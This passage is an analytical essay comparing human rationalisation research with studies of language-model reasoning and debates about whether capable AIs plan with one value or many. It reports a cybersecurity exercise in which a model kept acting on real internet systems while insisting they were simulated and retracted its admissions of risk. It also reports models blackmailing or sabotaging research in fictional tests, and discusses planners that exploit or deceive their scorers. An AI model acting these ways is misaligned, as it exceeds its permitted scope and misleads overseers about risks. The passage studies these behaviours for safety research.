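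Some of these contradictions may not be rationalisations. The wording of a question could affect which facts a model recalls. If it recalls the wrong release date for a film and reasons correctly from that date, its reasoning did produce its answer. In about half of the typical model's unfaithful pairs, the model changed its facts but not its argument. In 18%, it kept its facts and switched arguments, as in the example of the river, so faulty recall can't explain those pairs. If the same proportion holds for GPT-4o mini, that model clearly rationalised on about one pair in forty. Arcuschin and colleagues could also partly detect the lean towards yes or no inside the models before the reasoning began, which is some evidence of rationalisation.

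The method is similar to the one in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment. But Stafford's objection, that each shopper saw only one arrangement, doesn't apply here, because the same model answered both versions of each question.

More reasoning didn't always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was slightly less consistent when it could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) than when it could write about 1,000. With the smaller limit, it gave no definite answer at least once on 27% of the questions, often because it lacked information. With the larger limit, this fell to 6.5%, and the model sometimes invented reasons for answering yes or no. In this respect it resembled Gazzaniga's interpreter, which always supplies a reason, more than Haidt's dumbfounded students, some of whom admitted that they had none.

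### Problems that need the written steps

There is good evidence that models need written reasoning to reach the right answer on harder problems. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on three kinds of puzzle, including counting the business days between two dates and finding the largest connected region in a grid. The model solved between 15% and 18% of them without a chain of thought, and between 92.5% and 100% with one. The puzzles were selected for having a gap like this, so the figures don't show how common such problems are, but they do show that a chain of thought isn't always just commentary.

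Cox and colleagues repeated their tests on GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Its answers were considerably harder to predict from its early activity, except on the anachronism questions, where the AUC was above 0.9. Even on those questions, pushing the activity along w changed barely more answers than pushing it in a random direction. So a model's early activity may predict its answer without doing much to determine it. Cox and colleagues suggest that this kind of training makes a model depend more on the steps it writes, but they tested only one such model, and their steering method may not suit it.

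Reasoning can also improve a model's answers without justifying them. Arcuschin and colleagues gave six models problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students, and examined the solutions that reached the right answer. One problem asks for which powers n an equation has whole-number solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for n = 1, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out every higher power. The conclusion was correct, but the model had written no examination of those powers. When the researchers showed it the same step in a separate conversation, it classified the step as clearly invalid.

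Something other than the written argument must have led the model from one failed attempt to the right conclusion. The model could have remembered the answer, but similar shortcuts also appeared on an exam released after the models' training data ended. It could also have made a good guess about what the answer to such a problem would look like. As in Haidt's account of moral judgement, the argument supports a conclusion it didn't produce. Each of the three models trained to reason at length took fewer of these shortcuts than the ordinary model from the same developer.

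### Reasoning backwards from a known answer

In the experiments described so far, researchers had to work out whether a model's reasoning was post hoc. Liu and colleagues instead trained a model, Olmo 3 7B, to reason post hoc. They gave it 5,000 examples of each of their puzzles with the correct answer in the question, so it learned to write normal-looking reasoning towards an answer it could already see. During training, its score on the removal test fell relative to a model with ordinary training, as expected. But the question still included the answer during the test, so the model only had to copy it. The result is a useful check on the test, but it doesn't show how often other models reason this way.

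Developers sometimes produce such reasoning on purpose. They may have many questions with good answers but no worked solutions, so they get one model to write reasoning that leads to each answer and then train another model on the results. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied how strongly the known answer shapes such reasoning. One of their measures compares how uncertain the model is about each next word with and without the answer:

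dependence = average of [H(without the answer) − H(with the answer)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose eight words are equally likely to come next at some point in the reasoning, so the entropy is 3 bits. If seeing the answer narrows these to four equally likely words, the entropy falls to 2 bits, and the answer has removed 1 bit of uncertainty.

To reduce the dependence, Peng and colleagues told the model not to reveal the answer until the end. It used slightly fewer words from the answer, but its dependence rose from 47.5 to 52.5 on their adjusted scale. They compare this to people who try not to think of a white bear and keep thinking of one, since a model may have to keep track of an answer to avoid giving it away. This is plausible, but they measured only the dependence and didn't look for such tracking inside the model. The dependence fell to 33.3 when the model first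 outlined the kinds of step it would take, such as planning, inferring and checking, and then filled in the outline.

Training on backward reasoning can harm a model's performance. After Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on reasoning written in the ordinary backward way, its score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, fell from 70.0% to 33.3%. This was partly because the training questions included no comparable mathematics. When the researchers used the same questions and answers but had a specially trained model write the reasoning from outlines, the score was 44.2%. The way the reasoning was written therefore explains some of the drop, but probably not most of it.

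These results bear on Cushman's claim that people can learn something useful by rationalising what they have done. In a smaller comparison, Peng and colleagues tested models on a set of open-ended requests. Models trained on ordinary forward reasoning scored 45.2, and those trained on ordinary backward reasoning scored 44.0. Telling the writer not to reveal the answer raised the backward score to 45.5, or 45.8 with stronger instructions. Backward reasoning from outlines scored 48.2, or 55.1 when the specially trained model wrote it. Reasoning backward from a good answer can therefore produce better training material than reasoning forward, but in this comparison the advantage was at most 0.6 points unless the writer outlined the argument first. Similarly, how much Cushman's hiker, who knows only that she jumped, learns from rationalising may depend on how she looks for her reason.

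### Disowning words that someone else supplied

People in choice-blindness experiments often defend a choice they never made. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. He then filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as Claude's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. Unlike many people in the choice-blindness experiments, Claude usually answered that the word had been an accident.

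This seems better than what people manage, but the comparison is unfair because a random word is much more conspicuous than a photograph of a similar face. In a more informative step, Lindsey then added the pattern of activity that represents bread in the model to the model's activity at the point where it had read the sentence, before the word "bread" appeared. Claude then accepted the word as its own more often, and made up an explanation of why it had thought of bread.

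Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the pattern for a different word didn't have the same effect, and neither did adding the right pattern after "bread" had already appeared. So Claude's answer drew partly on its own earlier activity, not just on a judgment of whether "bread" was a likely thing to say, whereas Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain their responses much as an outsider would. Only Claude's answer about whether it meant the word drew on that activity, however. Claude confabulated its explanation of why it meant the word, since the real reason was that Lindsey had added the pattern. In one case Claude began to explain the word and then withdrew, apparently because the explanation was too strange.

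Other experiments have found a similar division. Lindsey sometimes added a pattern and asked whether the model noticed an unexpected thought. At best, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the thought about 20% of the time. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated this test on large models that anyone can download. These models often detected that something unusual had happened but could not identify it, and they tended to guess common, concrete things such as an apple.

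To check whether it meant to say something, a model needs some trace of what it was going to say. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found in *From Simulation to Enaction* that models trained as assistants largely settle on a topic before they write the first word of a reply to an open-ended request, much as Claude chose its rhyme before writing the rest of the line. If a researcher begins the reply on a different topic, the model becomes less certain about what to write next. Models trained only to predict text don't settle on a topic this way. The trace is a little like one of Bratman's intentions because it is a partial plan that narrows what comes next, but the experiment didn't test whether the model would keep to it if a better option came up.

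### Explaining away evidence against a task

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cybersecurity exercises in which its models had explained away evidence without prompting from researchers. The instructions said the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. The assessment focuses on Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated and continued with its task.

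Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the exercise separately to other copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the exercise, the model's reasoning clearly identified the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% and didn't mention whether it was real in the remaining 27%.

Part of this difference may be reasonable, because the copies hadn't seen the instructions, and someone told that everything around her is simulated should need stronger evidence to decide that it isn't. But this doesn't easily explain why the model grew more confident that it was in a simulation as evidence to the contrary accumulated. Anthropic paused the record of the exercise at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had settled on its plan, up to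 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By its 250th action, only about 15% did.

Anthropic also reran parts of the exercise with altered evidence, a version of the test that changes a model's reasoning to see whether its behaviour changes. At one point, the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88% when there were clearer signs of a real system, but it still went ahead in about 45% of runs, the same as before. If its stated belief in the simulation had been its main reason for continuing, weakening the belief should have made it stop more often. The belief did matter when a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet. The model then always abandoned that route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

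Some of the model's answers look like the attitude change that Festinger predicted in people who have committed to an action. When the model admitted a small chance of causing harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited what it was doing only 7% of the time.

A simpler explanation, which doesn't require anything like the discomfort in dissonance theory, is that language models tend to continue whatever pattern is already in their context. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the task's limits immediately before a harmful action, the model stopped in 90% of runs. When the model had taken three further turns since the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects that it contributed to the biased reading of the evidence.

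In July, Anthropic reported that the models had apparently acted as they did because they believed they were in a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

### Whether reasons shape later conduct

A model's reasons might influence what it does later even if they don't produce the action they accompany, as Cushman and Roskies think can happen in people. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from training. The researchers tried to improve Claude Sonnet 4's behavior in fictional tests that gave it a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmail or sabotaging research. At first the model misbehaved in 22% of the tests.

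The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar stories in which the AI behaved well. This reduced the rate only to 15%. They then produced new examples in which the AI still behaved well but was more likely to discuss its values and why the alternative would be wrong. Training on the best of these reduced the rate to about 3%. Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean explanations that the AI gives in its visible responses, since they had switched off the separate reasoning that Claude can do before it answers.

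The two sets of examples may have differed in other ways. To get the fuller explanations, the researchers added instructions telling the AI to do things such as be open about its uncertainty and respect rules, and these could also have changed what it did in the stories. A later experiment separates reasons from actions better, because its examples show a person facing an ethical dilemma and the AI only giving advice. Training on text about AIs facing temptation had reduced the rate to about 1%. Training on a small set of the advice conversations, with 1/28 as much text, improved the model's own conduct about as much.

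Giving advice wasn't enough by itself. In the last step of preparing the conversations, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped this step, the model misbehaved in 19% of the tests. The content of the reasons therefore made a large difference, as well as the practice of giving them.

This resembles the experiment by Strandberg and colleagues, in which people's political attitudes changed more if they had argued for an opinion than if they had only confirmed it. But Strandberg's participants were defending answers they thought they had given, whereas Claude learned from examples that researchers had selected and improved. The result with Claude shows that good reasons can be useful teaching material. It doesn't show that a model would improve by learning from reasons it invents for its own past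 actions, and Peng and colleagues' results suggest that some kinds of invented reasons would make it worse.

It is also unclear how the lesson works once learned. After training on the advice conversations, Claude wrote out the case against blackmail before declining to use it. That argument may have led Claude to decline. Or the training may have made blackmail unattractive to Claude before it wrote the argument, just as Fine's vegetarian is disgusted by meat before she can recall why she gave it up.

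## Whether a more capable AI would plan with many values or one

If training made blackmail unattractive to Claude before it wrote any argument, Claude has a value that can stop a plan. A much more capable AI might have many such values, each active only in some situations, or it might score every plan on one scale and search for the highest score. The difference matters for safety because an AI that searched hard for a high score could do great damage if the score left out something people care about.

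### The price of inconsistent preferences

The best-known argument for a single scale is that other people can exploit an agent whose preferences are inconsistent. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson imagines that a university offers you a full professorship at $5,000 a year in 1955. You prefer this to an associate professorship at $5,500 because of the prestige, and you prefer the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000 for the same reason. But you prefer the assistant professorship to the full one, because it pays so much more.

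You pay the dean a $20 bribe to swap your offer of a full professorship for an assistant one. You pay another $20 to switch to the associate professorship, and another $20 to return to the full professorship. You now have your original offer but $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

If you knew what the dean was planning, you could stop after the first swap. Gustafsson therefore describes a version that works on people who think ahead. The dean makes up to three offers, and the negotiation ends when you accept one:

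1. Pay $20 and keep the full professorship.
2. Take the associate professorship.
3. Take the assistant professorship.

If you refuse every offer, you keep the full professorship without paying. But you know you would accept the last offer, so refusing the associate professorship would make you an assistant professor. You would therefore accept the associate professorship, which means that refusing to pay $20 would make you an associate professor. You would rather be a full professor with $20 less, so you pay to keep a job you already had.

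An agent with an intention in Bratman's sense could decide at the start to refuse all three offers and then stick to that decision. Gustafsson rejects this reply because he thinks a rational choice depends only on what can still happen.

An AI developer would want to train away losses like these, and a capable AI might notice them and correct its own preferences. This is a good reason to expect such an AI not to have circular preferences. It is much weaker evidence about how the AI would plan because, as economists pointed out about people, consistent choices can look as if they were made by maximizing a single measure, whatever process produced them.

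### A planner that minimises one number

Engineers can also give an AI a single scale from the start. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, proposed a design of this kind while he was at Meta. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an engineering college, describe how it plans:

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, s₀.
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions, a₀, a₁ and so on.
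3. A world model predicts the state that would follow each action.
4. A cost module gives each predicted state a number, and the AI adds these up.
5. The actor searches for the sequence with the lowest total, and the AI carries out the first action or the first few.

In symbols, the AI minimises

total cost = C(s₀) + C(s₁) + … + C(s_T), where sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ)

*Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) describes a cost module with two parts. The designers fix the intrinsic cost, which plays the role of basic needs such as avoiding pain and hunger, and the critic learns to predict what that cost will be later. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds that the cost can cover several concerns, such as saving energy and completing a task. So an AI of this kind could have many values in one sense, but each would be a term in a sum. If Ana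 planned like this, concern about money could rule out the train only by adding enough to the total cost of taking it.

Researchers are now building planners that work in a similar way. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026), the system's goal is a picture of how things should look, represented as 256 patches with 1,280 numbers each. The system predicts where a sequence of actions would lead. Its basic measure of distance from the goal is the average squared difference between the predicted numbers and those of the goal picture, which combines 327,680 comparisons into one number. The system then takes the first action of the best sequence it has found, looks again and makes a new plan.

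Other systems combine search with something more like habit. *LeWAM* (2026) trains one network both to predict the consequences of actions and to suggest actions. The system can carry out a suggestion unchanged or start a search from it.

These systems show that an AI can plan with one measure, but not that it would arrive at one if its designers hadn't built it in. They also provide little evidence about language models, which developers train differently. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), LeCun considers language models a dead end and has left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI.

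### From many habits to one goal

Thane Ruthenis thinks an AI could start with many values and reduce them to one by itself. In *Value Formation*, he assumes that training first produces a collection of heuristics, which are learned responses to particular things in the AI's world model, much like shards. Training then produces a general search, which can take any goal and look for actions that would achieve it. Since training proceeds in small steps and the heuristics already work fairly well, it doesn't discard them. Instead, the heuristics come to steer the search, and Ruthenis illustrates this with people:

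- A heuristic can shape the input of the search. Someone in pain thinks only about how to make it stop.
- It can shape the process. Someone who is afraid of a thing flinches away from plans that include it.
- It can change the output. Someone who meets a sudden threat staggers back, whatever she had planned to do.

At this stage, Ruthenis's AI plans much as the fragment account describes, but it can also use its search to examine its heuristics. It imagines various situations, observes which heuristics respond, and infers what each is for. Cushman's hiker does something similar when she works out why she jumped. The AI can then pursue an inferred goal in situations where the original heuristic would never have responded.

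Finally, the AI combines these goals, a step Ruthenis calls value compilation. If two goals seem to serve a third, the AI adopts the third and stops caring about the original two. Ruthenis imagines a vain man who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows. The man concludes that he really values status, and is then happy to exchange them for yachts and champagne. When goals conflict, the AI can trade them off according to how strongly the heuristics respond, or break a goal down into the goals behind it. A smoker who wants to be healthy might realise that he smokes to relax and feel cool, and find a stylish fidget toy that does both.

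Ruthenis gives several reasons why a more capable AI would plan with one general goal instead of many heuristics. Conflicting heuristics can undo each other's work, and consulting a long list of them takes time. A general goal also gives guidance where specific heuristics don't apply.

He accepts that the result might be a short list of values instead of a single one, and that the result could depend on the order of events. Someone who reads about spiders online may decide she likes them, then move to a country full of them and discover that they terrify her. She might conclude that she likes spiders from a distance. If she had lived among them from the beginning, she might only have found them "kind of neat".

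Some heuristics could also interfere with the compilation. Ruthenis thinks this is how some people keep strict moral rules even when a more general principle would justify breaking one. A very capable AI could therefore keep several values if those values could block their own replacement. Ruthenis doubts that people could arrange this reliably. He fears that an AI that began by caring about humans would come to see them as one example of something more abstract, and give them up as easily as the vain man gave up his cars.

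### What a hard search finds

Turner thinks values guide the search for a plan and are not the target of that search. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. If he cares about her judgement and is clever enough, he will look for any plan she would rate highly, including plans that deceive her. She would then need to correctly judge every plan he could think of.

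A planner that minimises predicted cost could have the same problem. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a planner that learns to improve its plans. Training strengthens changes that reduce the cost predicted by a learned critic. If the critic repeatedly made the same mistake, training could strengthen changes that exploited it.

A search can select for scoring errors even if the AI isn't trying to fool its scorer. Suppose several plans are equally good, but the scorer makes a random error on each. The errors follow a standard normal distribution, so they average zero and about two-thirds lie between −1 and 1. The winner is then the plan with the most favorable error. The last column of the table covers a different danger. It gives the chance that the search includes at least one plan that fools the scorer completely, assuming that one plan in 1,000 does.

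| Plans considered | Expected error of the winner | Chance of including a plan that fools the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 63% |

Ordinary scoring errors are not a strong reason to search less. Suppose the plans' real quality varies as much as the scorer's errors do. On average, half of the winner's scoring advantage is then real. The best-scoring plan of 1,000 is about 2.3 units better than a typical plan, while the best-scoring plan of 10 is only about 1.1 units better. Searching more plans makes the winner fall further short of its score, but the AI still ends up with a better plan on average. A plan whose high score is unrelated to its quality is more dangerous.

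Turner answers that an AI can reason about which thoughts to pursue. Suppose an AI wants diamonds. It could study how to make them, or it could imagine in detail a superintelligent being that wants to trick it into believing that some plan produces diamonds. The AI can predict that imagining this being would get it fooled and leave it with few diamonds, so it has no reason to start, unlike an AI that cares only about its score.

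This helps with traps the AI can foresee, but the AI has to foresee them with the same world model that might be wrong. Turner accepts that his AI would sometimes choose a bad plan because of an ordinary scoring error, but he expects such errors to stay small because the AI wouldn't seek out extreme plans. That seems reasonable for a person choosing between three projects. It is less clear for an AI that considers millions of plans, because even a careful method of generating plans would occasionally produce a bad one that scores well.

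### Whether an explicit goal changes anything

Ruthenis and his critics disagree about what happens once an AI has worked out what its heuristics are for. In one of Ruthenis's examples, a man accepts a bet to sleep in a haunted house, without thinking of spiders. If he knew explicitly that he wanted to avoid spiders, he could make "no spiders" a requirement before planning anything. He would then realise that an abandoned house probably contains some, and refuse the bet without waiting to feel afraid.

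One critic replied that checking for spiders achieves nothing unless the man still dislikes them, because otherwise he would notice that the plan involved spiders and carry on. On this view, the old shard still makes him avoid spiders, and the explicit goal only makes him notice when a plan involves them. The critic also doubts that there is a separate planner that could take control from the shards. In the critic's view, planning is just shards responding to thoughts that they helped to produce, much as a language model continues from its own text.

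Ruthenis answered that people can plan for desires they don't currently feel, as when someone who feels sick orders a cake for next week. He suspected that a system that predicts the shards' demands gradually takes over the planning, but he wasn't sure how it would work or why it would appear.

The critic seems right that describing a desire doesn't create one. Ruthenis also seems right that an explicit goal lets someone apply a desire to situations that would never have triggered it. But neither point shows that an AI would merge its goals. The man could have both avoiding spiders and winning bets as explicit goals, and still have no fixed rate for trading one off against the other.

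The critic also doubts that an agent with many values would think merging them worthwhile. Someone who values time with her family wouldn't spend years away from them working out a formula for how good each possible evening would be. The formula might also be wrong. An AI that wanted a successor with the same values could copy itself. Ruthenis replied that a superintelligent AI would find the work easy, which removes much of the effort but doesn't by itself give the AI a reason to merge its values.

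Ruthenis and the critic also disagree about the human evidence. Ruthenis points to people who reorganise their lives around a philosophical argument. The critic thinks most of these people keep their old motives and add new justifications, which would make them examples of rationalisation rather than value compilation.

Turner also objected that Ruthenis described the general search as finding a minimum, which already assumes something close to a maximiser. Ruthenis replied that the effort of searching is one of the things the AI would minimise, so it would often settle for a plan that was good enough. But he also argued that this might not matter much, because a superintelligent AI's first idea could already be close to the best possible plan.

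### Committees with vetoes

An AI might also keep its values separate by giving each one a veto. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth imagines a committee that owns a pizza. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, and they exchange their pizza only if neither objects. They would swap plain cheese for either topping, and either topping for a pizza with both. But they would never swap pepperoni for mushroom, or the reverse.

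The committee has no preference between the two, but it isn't indifferent. If it were indifferent, any small improvement to one would make it prefer that one. The philosopher Elliott Thornley illustrates the difference in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may have no preference between them and still have none after you add a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It makes the person's preferences incomplete, so no utility function can represent them.

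Gustafsson's dean can't exploit Wentworth's committee. Every exchange must leave each member at least as well off, so no series of exchanges can bring the committee back to its original pizza with less money. Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any preferences over a finite number of options, provided the preferences contain no cycles. He also compares the committee to a market, where each trader can refuse a trade that would make her worse off.

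These vetoes are much stricter than Ana's spending limit, because a member objects to any loss, however small. If friendship, money and rest formed such a committee, Ana would never switch between her three plans, because every switch would mean a loss for at least one value. She would stay with whichever plan she adopted first, so the committee is safe from the dean, but its choice depends heavily on the order in which ideas arise.

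A less strict agent with preferential gaps could still lose money by swapping the egg for the album, then the album for the same egg with a dollar less, without ever acting against a preference. Thornley suggests that the agent can prevent this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. It can always follow this rule without acting against its preferences, as long as they don't contain certain kinds of cycles and it knows in advance what it will be offered. Gustafsson's arguments for the other requirements of expected utility theory assume that preferences are complete. Thornley concludes that the threat of exploitation gives us little reason to expect advanced AIs to maximise expected utility.

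### Why a committee might merge

Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that committees miss opportunities, and that their members can gain by giving up some of their vetoes. They imagine themselves sharing a pizza. Both put sausage first and cheese last, but they rank the other toppings differently:

- John prefers pepperoni to mushroom, and mushroom to anchovy.
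- David prefers anchovy to pepperoni, and pepperoni to mushroom.

John vetoes switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes switching from anchovy to pepperoni, but both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. So they sign a contract before any offers arrive. John gives up his veto, and a random draw determines whether David must give up his.

We can work out an example. Suppose they start with cheese and receive three offers, each equally likely to be any of the five toppings. If John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with a probability of 7/9, these are the chances of ending up with each pizza:

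| Final pizza | With all vetoes | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| Anchovy | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| Pepperoni | 23.2% | 28.0% |
| Sausage | 48.8% | 48.8% |

The contract moves 4.8 percentage points from mushroom to pepperoni and changes nothing else, so both people gain. After the random draw, they also behave as if they had a single ranking. If David gave up his veto, the ranking is sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. If he kept it, anchovy and pepperoni tie.

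Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge several gaps in the argument. The members might disagree about which offers are likely, or fail to agree on a contract. The members also think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Thornley replied that if they thought ahead throughout, they could accept anchovy to exchange it for pepperoni, and wouldn't need to change their preferences. Wentworth objected that real agents seldom know what they will be offered next, and Thornley answered that they can use probabilities.

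Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) supports Thornley by proving that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid both sure losses and missed sure gains, even when they are uncertain about the future. Petersen also argues that Thornley's rule doesn't slowly complete the agent's preferences, even though each option the agent turns down restricts its later choices. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't decide between hay and water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean it preferred hay all along. Petersen also proves that some gaps always remain in the preferences of agents that meet options they had never thought of.

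So a capable AI could avoid losses without a single ranking, but it might develop one anyway. Training that rewarded good results could favour the contract, and another participant in the debate argued that an AI with complete preferences would often be simpler. Thornley hopes to keep AIs from developing a single ranking, because he wants to use preferential gaps for safety. An AI with no preference between being shut down sooner and later would have less reason to resist shutdown.

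### Evidence from trained models

Early evidence came from a small network that learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, including Turner, reported that when the cheese was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They found eleven parts of the network that tracked the cheese, and could partly redirect the network by changing them. This looks like shard theory on a small scale, but Ruthenis expects values to merge only after an AI has developed a general search, and there is no sign that this network had one.

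Language models are a better test. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models of different sizes to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Larger models' choices contained fewer cycles and fitted a single utility scale better. This is the strongest evidence that AIs become more consistent as they grow, and it favours Ruthenis's view. But the models had to pick one outcome from each pair. If a model's choice depended on which outcome was listed first, the researchers treated it as close to indifferent. A preferential gap could produce the same pattern, and the experiment wasn't designed to tell the two apart. The models were also answering questions, so they may act differently when carrying out a task.

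Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied the consistency of models' mistakes. A clock that is always ten minutes fast makes a consistent mistake, while one that shows a random time does not. The researchers measured the inconsistent share of the error like this:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Bias is the average error, and variance measures how much the answers differ between attempts. Models became more incoherent the longer they reasoned. The effect of model size depended on the task, and in several cases larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. These results count against the idea that current models relentlessly pursue one goal. They don't show that the models have many values, because an agent with a single goal can also pursue it erratically.

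*Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu, Ghate and colleagues, 2025) is more directly relevant. It tested models in situations where two values conflicted. The models gave more weight to values such as avoiding harm in multiple-choice questions, but shifted towards values such as respecting the user's autonomy in open conversations. An agent with a fixed weighting of these values shouldn't change its priorities just because the format changes. Shard theory predicts this kind of shift, although a model with a fixed weighting might also show it if it described that weighting badly when asked.

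Training results are mixed. Kutasov and colleagues found that teaching Claude to give ethical advice improved its own conduct in quite different situations. But Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If one measure governed all of Claude's plans, changing that measure should affect all of them. The narrow changes fit better with many separate influences, but they could also mean that the training added a few local habits without changing the underlying measure.

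### Results that would favour each side

Researchers could use the discount test for Ana's tied plans to look for preferential gaps in models. They would take two outcomes that a model chooses about equally often and slightly improve one, by an amount that clearly affects the model's choice when nothing else differs. Ruthenis's theory predicts that such gaps will shrink as models become more capable and think for longer. If the most capable models kept them, even after learning that they had missed gains as a result, that would support Turner and Thornley.

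Researchers could also look inside a model. If they found a signal that scored plans for writing software, spending money and helping a friend, and changing it altered the model's choices in all three areas, that would be good evidence for a single measure. The evidence would be stronger if the signal also governed choices in situations unlike anything in training. If removing the weight a model gives to money changed only the plans in which money had come up, and not how it traded other values against each other, the model would look more like a collection of shards.

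Testing Turner's claim about evaluators needs a different experiment. Researchers could give an AI a world model in which its scorer overrates a few bad plans, and let it consider more and more plans. If it increasingly chose those plans, as the table of errors predicts, its values would be acting as a target for the search. Turner's view would gain support if the AI recognised where such plans were likely to be and stopped looking there, and did so more reliably as it became more capable.
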